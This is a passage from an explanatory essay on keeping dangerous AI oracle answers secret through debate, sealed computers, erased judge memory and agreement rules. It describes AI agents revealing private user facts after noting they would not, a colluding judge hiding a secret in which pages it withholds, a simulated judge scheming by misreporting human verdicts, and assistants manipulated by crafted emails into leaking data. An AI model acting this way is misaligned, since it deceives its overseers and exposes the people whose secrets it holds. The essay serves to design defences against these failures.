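When *p* is 50%, one provider can safely guard a secret worth as much as the penalty. Three providers can guard a secret worth 21 times the penalty, and five can guard one worth 155 times the penalty.

The formula describes thieves who weigh a profit against a fine. It might apply to a burglar who bribes a technician, but a fine won't deter a government looking for a new weapon. For the worst dangers, it may be safer to use a computer in a guarded room and shred its disks afterwards, though everyone then has to trust the guards.

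### What a verdict can give away

Deleting the session doesn't help if the verdict reveals the secret. *AgentTell* (2026) tested AI agents that had learned private facts about a user and then continued browsing the web. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned. In 784 of these (56.7%), its choices revealed the fact anyway. In one session, Claude noted that it was moving to a new site without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the guide to that plan.

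A judge with three possible verdicts can't reveal much. But if it can decide separately whether to release each of the oracle's forty pages, it has about a trillion possible verdicts, enough to encode any twelve-digit number. A judge colluding with someone outside could encode the tool's dimensions in its choice of which pages to withhold. Even an honest judge would show a burglar which pages it considered dangerous. The organisers should therefore limit the judge to a few verdicts written in advance, and announce every verdict at a fixed hour so that outsiders can't learn anything from the length of the hearing.

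Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles, each limited to messages short enough to be safe, might together deliver a dangerous message. They propose finishing with one oracle and settling its reward before starting the next. Using a fresh judge for each hearing follows the same principle, but the burglar with forty machines on his list can still collect the verdicts himself.

### What AI models write before they refuse

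It is most important to delete the judge's written reasoning. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models produce harmful reasoning before giving a safe answer. They tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, drawn largely from collections of harmful requests. Two of the 15, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-Flash-3, also scored the reasoning and the answer separately, from 1 to 5 on each of twenty kinds of harm. The table shows how often the reasoning scored at least 4 on some kind of harm while the answer scored below 4 on all of them.

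| Model | Harmful reasoning, safe answer | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 1,250 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 640 |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 200 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 8 |

The average across all 15 models was about 0.6%. In every model, the reasoning was slightly more harmful on average than the answers.

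Wu and colleagues used 1,993 prompts and four models. Other developers had altered two of the models so that they rarely refused. Of the 5,000 resulting cases, 46% had unsafe reasoning and 45% had unsafe answers. The TRACE paper doesn't report how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer. The totals imply that this happened in at least about 1% of cases, but the real share could be much higher.

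These percentages probably understate the problem for a judge, because a model that receives a harmful request can refuse at once, but a judge has to work out whether the tool would jam. The organisers would be prudent to assume that every hearing about a real danger leaves a dangerous record. The text may not be the whole record, since *Chain of Risk* cautions that visible reasoning may not faithfully reflect what a model computes internally, so the organisers should wipe the working memory as well.

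Keeping a cleaned-up record for auditors instead of deleting everything would be useful, but the available filters aren't good enough. Researchers usually grade filters by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasoningShield* that six existing filters all did worse on reasoning than on answers, in one case by 35.2 points. On a larger test, Meta's LlamaGuard-4 scored 56.2 on reasoning from open-source models and 33.7 on reasoning from commercial ones. A small filter the team trained specifically on reasoning scored 91.8 and 81.4, respectively.

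The 18 filters that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 66.3 on reasoning. The best scored 84.3, but it labelled 13.65% of the unsafe reasoning safe. If the organisers used it to screen 100 dangerous records before storage, it would pass about 14. On prompts with disguised harmful intent, its score fell to 39.

Another approach is to prevent the model from writing harmful reasoning. *Chain of Risk* tested this by adjusting the internal activity of three models as they responded. On 2,000 test prompts, this cut one model's unsafe reasoning from 237 cases to 54. But a judge steered away from harmful reasoning may be poor at judging whether an answer is dangerous, and nobody seems to have tested this.

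### A simulated human judge

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, outlines how a company might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use for AI research. During training, the judge that decides who wins each debate is a model that imitates human judgement.

Buhl and colleagues set two conditions for trusting this simulated judge. The human judgements it imitates must have only limited systematic error, and the simulation must have only limited systematic error in imitating them. If people were wrong in 5% of cases and the simulation departed from them in another 5%, it could be wrong in up to 10%.

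Random mistakes matter less in training, where they should average out over many rounds, than in a release hearing, where a single mistake may be irreversible.

Buhl and colleagues suggest checking the human side with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, but warn that good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. Researchers can look for familiar human biases in those questions, but not for biases they haven't thought of. It is also unclear how small the remaining error would have to be.

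The main worry about the simulation is that it might scheme by deliberately misreporting what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The proposed evidence against this is a set of tests showing that the judge isn't capable of such deception. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this argument would work for a very capable judge.

Erasing the hearing leaves only a verdict of a word or two, which makes scheming harder to notice because someone might have spotted it in the deleted reasoning. The safety case sketch also describes a reset, of an isolated data centre that does research for a fixed period such as 12 hours. But the data centre first sends out a report resembling a research paper, which the developers can check. The developers also log and monitor their conversations with a separate oracle.

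An honest judge might also be tricked into leaking the answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes how researchers got AI assistants to leak sensitive information by showing them specially written emails or web pages. An oracle trying to get its answer released could perhaps hide a message to the judge in the answer.

### Testing a judge on cases nobody reads

The same paper points out that checking an AI system's conclusion can expose the confidential data behind it. In one of its examples, a doctor has to review a conclusion drawn from medical records. Likewise, anyone checking a verdict about the locks would have to read about the tool.

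Testers could use harmless stand-ins, such as invented locks or old dangers that people have since fixed. To be 95% sure that a judge misses fewer than one danger in 100, they would need it to catch every danger in about 300 dangerous cases. They could feasibly make up 300 stand-ins, but a collection of 300 real dangers for people to read would be a target for criminals.

But a judge may do better on stand-ins than on real cases. It may have read about the old dangers during training, and the new ones are limited to what people can imagine. Suppose a judge releases 80% of safe answers and stops 98% of the dangerous stand-ins, but only 80% of real dangers. If there is a 20% chance that an answer is dangerous, a hearing appears from the tests to be worth 5.6 before counting leaks, but is really worth −1.6. The organisers would do better to withhold the answer, but they couldn't tell that from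 the test results.

Erasing the judge's memory makes some tests easier. Testers can give the judge the same case a hundred times and change one detail of presentation each time, such as which debater speaks first or how confident one of them sounds. A person would remember the case after the first hearing. If such a change alters the verdict, the judge is unreliable. Testers can discover this without knowing the right verdict, although the test would miss a judge that is consistently wrong. They could run it on real cases inside the sealed computer and let out only the number of changed verdicts.

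The organisers could also ask several fresh copies to judge each case and release the answer only if all of them agree. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar rule for important research papers, which must survive all of several debates. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would release only one dangerous answer in 1,000 and still release 73% of the safe ones. With a 30% chance of danger, the acceptable chance of a leak would rise from 0.25% to about 4%. But copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the organisers should use models from different developers.

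The counterfactual oracle's scoring method could be adapted to test judges on real dangers. In a few randomly chosen hearings, a machine in the sealed room could build the tool and try it on a lock. The computer would compare the result with the verdict, delete everything, and after fifty such trials report only the judge's total score. People would learn how accurate the judge was without learning how to open the locks. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people do read are only as good as the automatic scoring of the ones they don't, and the judge's score would depend on automatic scoring in the same way. The method might suit locks and software but not viruses, because the test would require making one.

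A cleared auditor probably still needs to read a small sample to check for dangers that no machine can test. Erasing the judges' memory therefore reduces the number of people who learn dangerous things but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

### Dangerous knowledge in the weights

Deleting a session removes only what the models learned during it. Their earlier knowledge stays in their weights, the numbers that are set during training and are the same in every new copy. The debater against release must know enough about burglary to see what page 31 makes possible, and the debater for release must know enough to respond. The judge needs some of this knowledge too.

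After the computer deletes its records of the hearing, a fresh copy of the debater can read the same forty pages and find the same flaw. Erasure therefore protects against someone who steals the records, but not against someone who has both the answer and the debater. A thief with the debater alone could use it to look for flaws in other products. The organisers could destroy their copy of the withheld answer, but anyone allowed to question the oracle could ask for it again.

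Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training material. Suppose that leaving out texts about cyberattacks cut a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. (The figures are invented.)

That result would create two problems for a release hearing. A model that scores 80% is still a capable hacker, and the loss could matter a great deal to a debater whose job is to find dangers. The test would measure hacking rather than judgement, but if a debater's success at spotting real dangers also fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 20 in 100 instead of 10.

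One compromise is to keep the dangerous knowledge in the debaters and use a judge that has as little of it as possible. Debate is meant to let a weaker judge follow stronger debaters, and the judge could learn what it needed during the hearing and then forget it. The organisers could also load reference works on locks and burglary into the sealed computer for each case and delete them with everything else afterwards. A judge that had just read about burglary would be easier to mislead than an expert, so the organisers would first need to test it against dishonest debaters.

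Outsiders could inspect such a judge freely, because its weights would contain little worth stealing. The debaters would need much stricter protection. Organisers could never publish the weights of a debater trained to find misuses, because anyone with enough computing power could then run it. They would have to guard those weights more closely than any single transcript, for as long as the dangers the debater could find remained.
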